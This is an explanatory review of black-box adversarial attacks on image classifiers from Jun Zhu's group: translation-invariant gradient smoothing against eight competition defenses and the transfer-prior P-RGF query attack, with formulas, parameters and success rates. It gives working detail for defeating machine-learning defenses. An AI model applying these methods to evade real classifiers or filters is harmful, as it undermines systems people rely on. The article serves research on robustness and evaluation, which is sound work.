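# Translation-invariant and transfer-prior black-box attacks from Jun Zhu's group

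## The defenses and the claim that they resisted black-box attacks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, but so slightly that a person still sees the same picture. In 2019 Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing published two ways of making such images for classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see. The first, described by Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, makes its images using only other models, without querying the target classifier. The second, P-RGF, queries the target and uses another model's gradient to reduce the number of queries. For the first method, Dong and colleagues chose eight defenses, including one from their own group, with a good record against images made on other models.

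### Adversarial examples, surrogates and transfer

A classifier learns by gradient descent on a loss J, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label y. Training computes how J changes with each weight in the network, then shifts the weights to make J smaller. An attacker can use the same calculation with the weights held fixed, computing how J changes with each pixel value and then shifting the pixels to make J larger.

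A perturbation limit, ε, keeps the adversarial image looking like the original. Most of the experiments here measure the perturbation by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, each of the 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image can change by up to 16. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an ℓ2 limit a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere in the image.

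In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. Without the gradient, a black-box attacker can either query the target model and read its output scores, or build the adversarial example on a surrogate model they control and hope that it also fools the target. If it does, researchers say that the example transfers. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) put the share of examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. The usual explanation for transfer is that separately trained models learn similar decision boundaries around a given image.

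### FGSM, MI-FGSM and diverse inputs

The simplest of the three attacks on which the later work builds is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x^{real} + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{real}, y))$$

Every pixel value changes by the full allowance ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack within the limit if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Because it isn't, an iterative version (I-FGSM, or the basic iterative method) takes T smaller steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each one.

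Taking more steps makes a white-box attack much stronger but a black-box attack weaker. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard image-classification dataset, using the network Inception v3 as the surrogate. Single-step FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of the images and a different network, Inception v4, on 28.2%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 100% but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. They attributed the drop to overfitting, in which the iterations settle into some peculiarity of the surrogate's loss surface that other models do not share.

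Their remedy, MI-FGSM, is the same iteration with a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here g starts at zero and μ sets how much of the past to keep. Gradients vary considerably in size between steps, so each is divided by its ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) to put them on one scale. With μ = 1, which worked best, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. Success against Inception v4 rose to 48.8%, and the white-box rate stayed at 100%. Successive steps pointed in more consistent directions than before, which fits the idea that momentum helps the search get past local peculiarities. Dong and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that steadier steps add up to a perturbation with a larger ℓ2 norm, and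 that the extra size helps.

Attacking several surrogates together improves transfer further. The group averaged the models' logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, and ran MI-FGSM on the average. Examples made this way on three undefended networks fooled Inception v3, which was not among them, 87.9% of the time.

The diverse-inputs method (DIM) aims to reduce the overfitting in a different way. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compute some gradients on altered copies of the image. At each step, with a set probability, they resize the image to a random size and pad it with zeros; otherwise they use the plain image. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the picture. This applies data augmentation, a standard guard against overfitting in training, to the attack.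 Combined with momentum and at a perturbation limit of 15, DIM raised the success rate of examples made on Inception v3 against Inception v4 from 36.6% to 63.9%. Random resizing and padding began as a defense, in a paper that also had Cihang Xie as first author.

### The 2017 competition

Much of the evidence for the defenses came from a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It had one track for defenses, one for untargeted attacks (any wrong label will do) and one for targeted attacks (the attacker must produce a chosen label). Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on every image and then every defense on every resulting image, so the attacks could not query the defenses or compute their gradients. Teams had 1,000 images for development, and a secret set of 5,000 decided the final ranking. For each batch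 of 100 images, the organisers drew the perturbation limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. Dong and colleagues fixed the limit at 16, the contest's maximum, for their 2019 experiments on a 1,000-image set from the competition.

A defense earned one point for each adversarial image it classified correctly. Its score was its total points divided by the product of the number of attacks and the number of images, which equals its average accuracy across all attacks in the pool.

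The final round had 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks. TsAIL, a team from Zhu's group, came first in all three tracks. Its attacks used MI-FGSM, and its defense, a denoiser called HGD, scored 95.3%.

This kind of average can make a defense look stronger than it is, because the pool included weak attacks. Among them were the targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker than the untargeted ones. They also calculated afterwards each defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. HGD's accuracy fell to 11.8% by this measure, and the highest score for any defense was 53.6%, achieved by the entry in 24th place. The winning untargeted attack did not cause HGD's low score, since it fooled HGD on only 13.6% of images in the official results that Xie and colleagues reproduce. So at least one competitor had already fooled the top defense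 on most images without seeing its gradients. The organisers still took the averages as a sign that real applications might reach reasonable robustness against black-box attacks.

### How the eight defenses work

Three of the eight defenses are ordinary networks trained with adversarial examples added to their data, a method called adversarial training. This takes a lot of computation at ImageNet's size, so earlier researchers had generated the examples with one-step attacks on the model being trained. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that the model can then reduce its training loss by making the loss surface curve sharply near each image, which makes the one-step gradient a poor guide for the attack. For Inception v3, the average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after such training. The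 model had mostly learned to make the one-step attack ineffective, and adversarial examples generated on undefended models still fooled it.

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the examples from other models, trained in advance and then frozen. The model in training has no influence over those gradients and cannot spoil them. The 2019 experiments used two Inception v3 networks trained this way, with ensembles of three and four models, and one Inception ResNet v2. The last of these won the contest's first development round, after which Tramèr's team released it publicly. Others built on it at once: Goodfellow (2017) reported in a talk that all ten leading entries in the third development round used ensemble adversarial training in some form. By the final round the Inception ResNet model on its own, now a baseline, scored 77.3% and sat in 56th place. (A costlier alternative, PGD adversarial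 training, runs a strong iterative attack against the model itself at every training step. None of the eight used it.)

The other five are input-cleaning defenses, which process the image before it reaches a classifier.

HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser, is a neural network that predicts the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained such a network to match the clean image pixel by pixel. At ε = 16, against attacks computed on the classifier behind it, this removed more than 60% of the average pixel error. Accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. The little noise that remained grew as it passed through the classifier's layers, a problem they call error amplification. They therefore changed the training loss to

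$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

where x is the clean image, x̂ the denoised one and f_l the classifier's output at a layer near the top. The denoiser now had to remove whatever noise mattered to the classifier, and could leave the rest. Its training set was 210,000 adversarial images made with FGSM and I-FGSM, and the black-box test used the same two methods on one new surrogate. That is a narrow test for a general claim. Dong, Pang and Zhu are among the paper's authors and also wrote the 2019 attack.

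Random resizing and padding came second in the contest with 92.4%. It enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros. The entry used Tramèr's Inception ResNet v2 as its classifier and averaged predictions over 30 random draws, with random flips. Its designers reasoned that iterative perturbations depend on exact pixel positions, so a small shift or change of scale should break them.

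JPEG compression and total variance minimization both come from Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. The first saves the image as a JPEG at quality 75 out of 100 and reopens it, which discards small variations in pixel values. The second keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image z by minimising

$$\|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

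where M marks the pixels kept and TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The first term holds z close to the surviving pixels and the second makes it smooth, so fine-grained noise tends to disappear. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defense eliminated 90% of strong black-box attacks. They meant the most effective of their transformations, with networks trained on transformed images. JPEG compression was one of their simple baselines.

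The eighth defense, Anil Thomas's third-place entry, applies a series of transformations to the image, including JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming. It scored 91.5%.

### Hidden gradients and the remaining claim

By the time of the 2019 attack, nobody could defend most of these methods as secure in general. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had examined nine defenses that were accepted at ICLR 2018, another machine-learning conference, and claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which means that the defense leaves the classifier's mistakes in place but denies the attacker a useful gradient. A defense can do this by including a step with no derivative, such as JPEG compression, by adding randomness, so that a single gradient sample is misleading, or by running a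 computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

An attacker can get past a cleaning step that has no derivative by running it normally in the forward direction and, when computing the gradient, treating it as if it left the image unchanged, which is nearly true. To counter randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely this way, and the other partly. For random resizing and padding on an ordinary Inception v3, the designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%, with a perturbation limit of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They also reduced accuracy under Guo's transformations to 0%.

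*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that a standard iterative attack through HGD's denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%. The attack needed no special tools because HGD did not hide its gradient. Liao and colleagues had not tried this attack, and they concede in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks ignored the denoiser and should count as oblivious ones.

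The ICLR study left out ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr's team had argued only that it was secure against black-box attacks. Black-box security was also the only claim not yet refuted for the input-cleaning defenses. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on an attack contest held that year, states that HGD and the randomized defense fail against white-box attacks, but describes both as robust in the black-box case "to existing transfer attacks", based on the NIPS results.

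If a defense only hides gradients, its decision boundary has hardly moved, and examples from a surrogate should fool it easily. Athalye's team lists black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones as a symptom of hidden gradients. These defenses showed the opposite pattern. Either the cleaning and retraining removed what a surrogate's perturbation relies on, or the transfer attacks of 2017 were not very good. The success rates that Dong and colleagues measured in 2019 for the three older attacks, with Inception v3 as the only surrogate and ε = 16, fit both explanations.

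| Defense | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception v3 (three models) | 15.6% | 20.5% | 24.2% |
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception v3 (four models) | 14.7% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception ResNet v2 | 7.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| HGD | 2.1% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Random resizing and padding | 6.5% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| JPEG compression | 19.9% | 20.3% | 30.7% |
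| Total variance minimization | 18.8% | 19.4% | 24.4% |
| Third-placed entry | 9.8% | 12.9% | 18.0% |

The rates are low, but they increase from left to right in every row, and nothing in the defenses' design indicates where the increase should stop. Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical result bounds the error only for future attackers who are not "much stronger", on average, than those in training. The translation-invariant attack later reached an average of 82% against the same eight defenses, though part of the increase came from using four surrogates instead of one.

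## The translation-invariant attack on eight defenses

Dong and colleagues attributed the low success rates to differences in which parts of a picture the networks rely on. They compared three ordinary networks with four of the defenses using class activation mapping, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a prediction. The ordinary networks' maps looked similar to one another but different from the defenses' maps. An attack on a single picture follows the surrogate's gradient at that picture, so the perturbation depends heavily on the regions the surrogate uses and has less effect on a model that relies on other regions.

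The evidence for this diagnosis is fairly thin, because the paper shows the maps in only one figure and does not measure how much they differ across the dataset. Dong and colleagues also cite a finding by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that defended models' gradients line up with what a person sees in the picture, while ordinary models' gradients look like noise, so the gradients differ in texture as much as in location.

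### From shifted copies to a smoothed gradient

Their remedy was to search for one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the picture. Let T_ij(x) be the picture x moved by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, where i and j each run from −k to k. The attack maximises a weighted sum of losses:

$$\arg\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x^{real}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

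The weights w_ij add up to 1. Larger shifts should get smaller weights, because the attacker submits the unshifted picture. Putting all the weight on the unshifted copy is the same as running the ordinary attack.

By the chain rule, the gradient of this sum at a picture x̂ is

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big|_{x = T_{ij}(\hat{x})}\right)$$

Each term is the surrogate's gradient for one shifted copy, moved back by the same amount so that its entries line up with the original pixels. There are (2k+1)² copies. With k = 7, the value in the main experiments, every step of the attack would need 225 gradients. Athalye and other researchers, working on physical objects that fool classifiers, had kept a similar cost down by sampling a few transformed copies at random. Dong and colleagues found a cheaper way, which is also why they chose shifts over rotations or changes of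 scale. They assumed that for small shifts the gradient hardly changes:

$$\nabla_x J(x, y)\big|_{x = T_{ij}(\hat{x})} \approx \nabla_x J(x, y)\big|_{x = \hat{x}}$$

Now every term contains the same gradient, moved by a different amount, and the attacker has to compute it only once. Adding up weighted, shifted copies of one array is a convolution, so the whole sum becomes W * ∇J, where the kernel W is a small grid that holds the weights. One gradient and a 15×15 kernel stand in for 225 gradients. The one-step version of the attack, TI-FGSM, is

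$$x^{adv} = x^{real} + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x^{real}, y))$$

The same substitution works in any attack that uses gradients. In TI-MI-FGSM, the attacker smooths each new gradient before normalising it and adding it to the running total. TI-DIM does the same with DIM's gradients.

A small kernel makes the effect of the convolution easy to follow. Dong and colleagues' linear kernel has weights proportional to (1 − |i|/(k+1)) · (1 − |j|/(k+1)). For k = 1 this gives

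$$W = \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

or 1/4 at the centre, 1/8 at each side and 1/16 at each corner. Take a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard. At a +1 pixel the four side neighbours are −1 and the four corner neighbours are +1, so the smoothed value is 1/4 − 4/8 + 4/16 = 0. The same happens at every −1 pixel, and the pattern vanishes. A gradient of +1 everywhere stays at +1, because the weights add up to 1.

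Real gradients mix fine and broad patterns, and FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the gradient is a checkerboard of ±5 plus a constant 1, so its values alternate between 6 and −4. Plain FGSM raises half the pixels by ε and lowers the other half. Smoothing leaves only the constant 1, so TI-FGSM raises every pixel by ε. Smoothing thus replaces a fine-grained perturbation with a broad one of the same ℓ∞ size, even when the broad part of the gradient is much weaker than the fine part.

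### The width of the Gaussian kernel

Besides the linear kernel, Dong and colleagues tried a uniform kernel, with equal weights, and a Gaussian kernel, which they used for the main results. Their description of the Gaussian is inconsistent, and anyone reproducing the attack has to resolve this. They set the standard deviation to σ = k/√3 on the grounds that this makes the kernel's radius 3σ. For k = 7, this gives a σ of about 4.0 pixels and a 3σ of about 12, well beyond the kernel's edge. A radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3, or about 2.3 pixels. In a doctoral thesis supervised by Zhu, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning*, Dong (2021) repeats k/√3 but omits the remark about the radius.

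The available code suggests that σ is k/3. The documentation for the group's own attack library, thu-ml's *ares.attack package*, lists a Gaussian kernel of length 15 and a parameter nsig, set to 3, which it describes only as the kernel's sigma. Torchattacks, another library that implements the attack, has the same defaults but describes nsig as the kernel's radius. For a related attack, Torchattacks builds the kernel from evenly spaced points between −nsig and +nsig standard deviations. With 15 points across six standard deviations, σ is 14/6 pixels, or k/3. If the group's library works the same way, the printed √3 is probably a typo for 3.

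The weight at the middle of the kernel's edge is about 1% of the central weight with σ = k/3 and about 22% with σ = k/√3. The larger σ makes the kernel closer to the uniform kernel, which did worst overall.

### Results against the eight defenses

On the 1,000 competition images, Dong and colleagues ran the iterative methods for ten steps of 1.6 each, adding up to the limit of 16. The surrogates were four ordinary networks without defenses: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet v2. The attack did not take into account how the target defenses worked. The success rate is the share of adversarial images that a defense misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified without the attack.

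With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, smoothing raised FGSM's success rate against HGD, the contest's winning denoiser, from 2.1% to 18.4%. MI-FGSM's rate rose from 6.9% to 25.7% and DIM's from 9.7% to 38.3%. The success rate against JPEG compression rose least, from 30.7% to 37.0% under DIM. The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the smoothing. Plain DIM averaged 20% across the eight defenses with Inception v3 and 37% with Inception ResNet v2, while TI-DIM averaged 41% and 61%.

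The headline figure of 82% comes from attacking all four surrogates together.

| Defense | TI-DIM, Inception v3 only | DIM, four surrogates | TI-DIM, four surrogates | Gain from smoothing with four (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception v3 (three models) | 46.9% | 66.0% | 84.8% | 18.8 |
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception v3 (four models) | 47.1% | 63.3% | 82.7% | 19.4 |
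| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception ResNet v2 | 37.4% | 45.9% | 78.0% | 32.1 |
| HGD | 38.3% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 24.9 |
| Random resizing and padding | 36.8% | 51.7% | 81.4% | 29.7 |
| JPEG compression | 37.0% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 0.9 |
| Total variance minimization | 44.2% | 64.1% | 79.8% | 15.7 |
| Third-placed entry | 41.4% | 63.7% | 83.1% | 19.4 |
| Average | 41.1% | 61.9% | 82.0% | 20.1 |

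Plain DIM's success rate rose from 20% to 62% when the attack used all four surrogates instead of Inception v3 alone, and smoothing added another 20 points. With only DIM, the 2018 method, and four public networks, an attacker could have fooled most of these defenses on more than half the images. Against JPEG compression, smoothing added only 0.9 points, or nine images out of 1,000.

The appendix repeats the tests under an ℓ2 limit of 10√d, where d is the number of pixel values. This allows a root-mean-square change of 10 per value. Smoothing helped less under this limit. With four surrogates, average success rose from 50% for DIM to 62% for TI-DIM, but success against JPEG compression fell slightly, from 60.3% to 58.4%. One-step FGSM barely improved, from 20.9% to 21.8%.

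The kernel's shape clearly affected success. TI-DIM on Inception v3 averaged 30% across the eight defenses with a uniform kernel, 40% with a linear one and 41% with a Gaussian. The linear kernel worked best for TI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues then varied the Gaussian's length from 1 (the plain attack) to 21. Success against the five defenses they tested rose with length and levelled off after 15.

They made both choices by comparing success rates on the defenses they were attacking. The finished attack sends no queries, but someone without access to the targets could not have tuned it this way. The curve is flat beyond 15, which suggests that a rough guess at the length would have worked nearly as well, at least if the guess was high.

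### A gap in the derivation

To support their assumption about gradients, Dong and colleagues shifted the 1,000 clean images by up to 10 pixels in each direction and fed them to the four surrogates. The average loss changed smoothly and fairly little across the shifts. They concluded that the networks are nearly translation-invariant over this range.

But the derivation requires the gradient to stay the same, and a nearly constant loss does not establish that. A function's slope can change a great deal while its value barely changes, and averaging over 1,000 images hides changes in individual ones. In his thesis, Dong assumes that the loss is equal and then separately assumes that the gradients are equal.

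There is a more serious problem, which neither the paper nor the thesis raises. Suppose a network were exactly invariant, so that J(T_ij(x), y) = J(x, y) for every picture x and every shift in the range. Differentiating both sides gives

$$T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big|_{x = T_{ij}(\hat{x})}\right) = \nabla_x J(x, y)\big|_{x = \hat{x}}$$

The gradient moves with the picture, so moving the shifted picture's gradient back gives the original gradient. If the edge of a dog's ear affects the classifier's output, it still does when the ear is five pixels further left, and the gradient there has also moved five pixels left. Every term in the exact sum is therefore the ordinary gradient. Since the weights add up to 1, the sum is the ordinary gradient too, without any smoothing. The same result follows more directly from the loss function, because a weighted average of equal losses is that same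 loss.

The smoothing appears only because the approximation uses the same gradient for every shifted copy of the picture. The thesis assumes that shifting the picture changes neither the loss nor the gradient. Both assumptions can hold exactly only if the gradient matches its own shifted copies, which (ignoring the borders) makes it constant across the picture. Convolution leaves a constant gradient unchanged, so the method would then be identical to the attack it improves on.

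Shifted copies can still be useful. Real networks are not exactly translation-invariant, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, so the true average gradient over 225 copies would differ somewhat from the ordinary gradient. DIM benefits from a similar kind of averaging. But the convolution is a different operation, and the more invariant a network is, the worse the convolution approximates the exact sum for any gradient with fine detail. The paper does not report a run with all 225 gradients, which would have shown how much of the gain came from shifting and how much from smoothing.

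The size of the shifts also fits the diagnosis poorly. Seven pixels is about 2% of the width of a 299-pixel image, and it is hard to see how such a small shift would move a perturbation from the regions the surrogate uses to the different regions a defense uses.

### The low-frequency explanation

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on shifts. They treat smoothing as a filter that removes fine, rapidly alternating detail (high frequencies) and keeps broad patterns (low frequencies). *CAAD 2018*, the contest paper that Sharma co-wrote, describes the winning attack, which had already used smoothing by applying a Gaussian filter to the gradient at each iteration.

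Sharma and colleagues tested whether low frequencies matter in themselves or whether any narrower search would help. They restricted MI-FGSM's perturbations to chosen frequencies using the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves. They compared four masks that kept the same number of components, taken from the lowest frequencies, the middle, the highest or at random. At one setting, each mask kept 128² of the 299² components, or about 18%. The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every test, so narrowing the search was not enough by itself. A 7×7 Gaussian filter, close to the kernel in the translation-invariant attack, produced the same trends.

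Their main target was Tramèr's Inception ResNet v2, first alone and then behind the cleaning steps of the contest's top four defenses. Low-frequency perturbations fooled all of these far more often than unrestricted ones. In one test, they made the perturbations on the bare network, and putting HGD's denoiser in front of it did not change the success rate. They concluded that the defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an undefended one.

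Restricting perturbations to low frequencies gave no benefit against NASNet-Large, the undefended model. White-box attacks did worse with the restriction, and transfer from other undefended networks did not improve. On this account, the defenses had reduced vulnerability mainly at high frequencies, so a low-frequency attack puts all of its allowed perturbation where they had changed little. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether low-frequency perturbations are intrinsically harder to resist or adversarial training produced too few of them.

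This explanation fits the pattern of gains in Dong and colleagues' results better than the one based on image regions. Smoothing helped most against Tramèr's Inception ResNet v2, and Sharma and colleagues report that all of the contest's top four defenses included that network. The eight defenses were therefore much less independent than they look. Smoothing helped least against JPEG compression and total variance minimization, neither of which involves adversarial training, whether the attack used four surrogates or Inception v3 alone. HGD's weakness also makes sense, because its denoiser was trained on FGSM and I-FGSM noise, without any smooth perturbations.

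The claim about undefended models rests on one target and needs some qualification. In their appendix, Dong and colleagues tested smoothing on six undefended networks, using a smaller 7×7 kernel. Transfer among their four surrogate networks changed little, and in a few cases it fell. But success against VGG-16, an older design, rose by 10 to 15 points with every surrogate and every attack, and success against an earlier version of the 152-layer ResNet rose by 8 to 11. Differences in the image regions the networks rely on might explain this, but the paper shows no heat map for VGG-16.

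The original idea of shifting is still useful. A perturbation that has to survive small shifts will tend to be smooth, regardless of the derivation, because moving a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its own negative, while moving a broad patch by one pixel barely changes it. This helps explain the gains against random resizing and padding, which moves and rescales the picture before classifying it, but it cannot explain the gains against the three adversarially trained networks, which classify the picture as it arrives.

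When Sharma and colleagues compared example images at ε = 16, they could see the low-frequency (smooth) perturbations, although the pictures still plainly showed the same objects. They argue that a small ℓ∞ limit does not guarantee an invisible change, contrary to what researchers had commonly assumed. They did not test this on a panel of viewers or examine images from the translation-invariant attack, but that attack's perturbations are also smooth and have the same limit. The contest's rules constrained only the ℓ∞ norm, so the 82% figure stands on the terms under which the defenses earned their reputation. But Dong and colleagues' definition also requires an adversarial image to be visually indistinguishable from the original, and many of their images may not meet it.

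## The transfer-based prior and attacks by query

An attacker who relies on transfer alone can't tell whether a step raised the target's loss, and keeps following the surrogate's gradient even where it points the wrong way. If the attacker can query the target and read its scores, they can use the score for the correct label to compute the loss J at any image they submit, but this approach takes many queries. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number by using the surrogate's gradient as a first guess at the target's.

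### Estimating a gradient from scores

The obvious way to estimate the gradient is one pixel value at a time. The attacker queries the target with the value raised by a small amount σ and again with it lowered by σ, then divides the difference in loss by 2σ. For an image with D = 268,203 pixel values, each gradient takes 536,406 queries, and the attack needs a new gradient at every step.

Random gradient-free estimation (RGF) changes all the pixel values at once. The attacker draws q random directions u₁ to u_q, each a vector of length 1, and computes

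$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{J(x + \sigma u_i, y) - J(x, y)}{\sigma}\, u_i$$

Each fraction approximates the slope of the loss along one direction, and multiplying it by u_i gives a vector along that direction. The estimate takes q + 1 queries, including one for the unchanged image.

The attacker rescales the estimate before taking a step, so only its direction matters. Its accuracy can be measured by the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For uniformly random directions, the expected cosine is about √(q/(D + q − 1)). With q = 50, as Cheng and colleagues used, this is 0.0137. Reaching 0.5 would take about 89,000 queries per step. In so many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the attacker learns very little from each query. Andrew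 Ilyas and colleagues had shown that estimators of this kind are already close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing else about the gradient, so any large reduction in queries has to come from prior information.

### Sampling towards the surrogate's gradient

Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and let α be the cosine between v and the target's true gradient. (If α is negative, the attacker reverses v.) P-RGF, the prior-guided version of RGF, draws its directions as

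$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\, r_i$$

where r_i is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. The weight λ sets how strongly the directions lean towards v. To choose it, Cheng and colleagues minimise the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate, after rescaling the estimate by whatever constant brings it closest. Writing M for D + 2q − 2, the best weight is

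$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M\alpha^2 \le 1 \\[4pt] \dfrac{(M\alpha^2 - 1)(1 - \alpha^2)}{D\alpha^2(2q - M\alpha^2) - 1} & \text{if } 1 < M\alpha^2 < 2q - 1 \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } M\alpha^2 \ge 2q - 1 \end{cases}$$

When λ\* = 0, v is no closer to the true gradient than a typical random direction, and the attacker searches only perpendicular to it. The attacker uses v directly and skips the q queries when λ\* = 1, because v is then close enough to the true gradient. Between these values, the attacker combines v with perpendicular directions. λ\* rises with α and, for any useful v, falls as q grows, because an attacker with more queries needs the surrogate less.

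For D = 268,203 and q = 50, the cut-offs are α ≈ 0.0019 and α ≈ 0.019. At the upper cut-off, v is as accurate as an estimate from 99 uniformly random directions. At α = 0.01, λ\* is about 0.013, and the estimate's expected cosine with the true gradient is about 0.0146, compared with 0.0137 for uniform sampling and 0.010 for v alone. λ\* is small because all 50 directions share the same v component, which accumulates in the average while the random parts partly cancel. With λ = 0.5, the estimate would be almost parallel to v, and its cosine with the true gradient would be only 0.0103.

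A gradient estimate with a low average cosine can still support a successful attack, because each step raises the loss roughly in proportion to the cosine and the small gains add up. Uniform sampling had an average cosine of only 0.0137 but eventually fooled Inception v3 on 97.7% of images. One reviewer, in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), found the average cosine so low that the estimate seemed "not very useful". That objection applies better to the size of P-RGF's improvement. At α = 0.01, uniform sampling would need 57 directions to match P-RGF with 50, so the saving is modest. The weight on v also stays below 0.08 until α reaches 0.018, then climbs steeply to 1. The attacker therefore either gives v little weight or uses it alone, and most of P-RGF's saving probably comes from the steps that use v alone.

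### The cost of estimating α

The attacker doesn't know α and has to estimate it from queries too. By definition it is v · ∇J divided by the length of ∇J. One query at x + σv gives the numerator. For the length, the attacker measures the slope along S further random directions w_s. The squared slope along a random direction averages ‖∇J‖²/D, so

$$\|\nabla J\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\frac{J(x+\sigma w_s, y) - J(x,y)}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

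A second reviewer complained that the submission had ignored the queries needed for this estimate and had not analysed the estimation error. Cheng and colleagues replied that they used S = 10. They also ran the attack with the true length, which a real attacker could not know. Against Inception v3 it needed 768 queries on average, compared with 745 using the estimate, so the estimation error did not visibly hurt the attack. The reviewer still regretted that they had not said how often they repeated the estimate. In the revised paper, they explain that they repeat it every ten steps because the length changes slowly. Estimating α therefore adds about two queries per step, compared with 51 for a full RGF estimate.

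### Gradient averaging and the data-dependent prior

An appendix to the paper describes a simpler way to use v. The attacker makes an ordinary RGF estimate, scales it to length 1 and takes a weighted average of it and v, with weight μ on v. The best μ is about α/(α + β), where β is the expected cosine of the RGF estimate. At α = 0.01, this average would have a cosine of about 0.0169, higher than P-RGF's 0.0146.

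The best μ never quite reaches 1, so Cheng and colleagues set a threshold of 0.414, above which the attacker uses v alone. In the example, μ crosses this threshold at α ≈ 0.0097, about half of P-RGF's cut-off. At α = 0.01 the attacker would therefore use v alone, which saves the 50 queries but gives a lower cosine of 0.010.

Both methods can also use what Ilyas and colleagues called a data-dependent prior. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can search among coarse patterns. Each random direction starts as a 50 by 50 colour grid with 7,500 values, which the attacker enlarges to the size of the image by repeating each value over a block of about six by six pixels. The search misses any part of the gradient that varies within a block, but it covers far fewer dimensions. By the paper's formulas, this improves on uniform sampling as long as the coarse patterns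 hold more than about 3% of the gradient's squared length.

### Results on undefended networks

The main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, a 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate and a cap of 10,000 queries per image. The ℓ2 limit allowed a root-mean-square change of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack. Success rates were between 97.7% and 100%.

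| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| P-RGF | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Gradient averaging | 735 | 320 | 250 |
| RGF with data-dependent prior | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| P-RGF with data-dependent prior | 649 | 250 | 232 |
| Gradient averaging with data-dependent prior | 644 | 239 | 240 |

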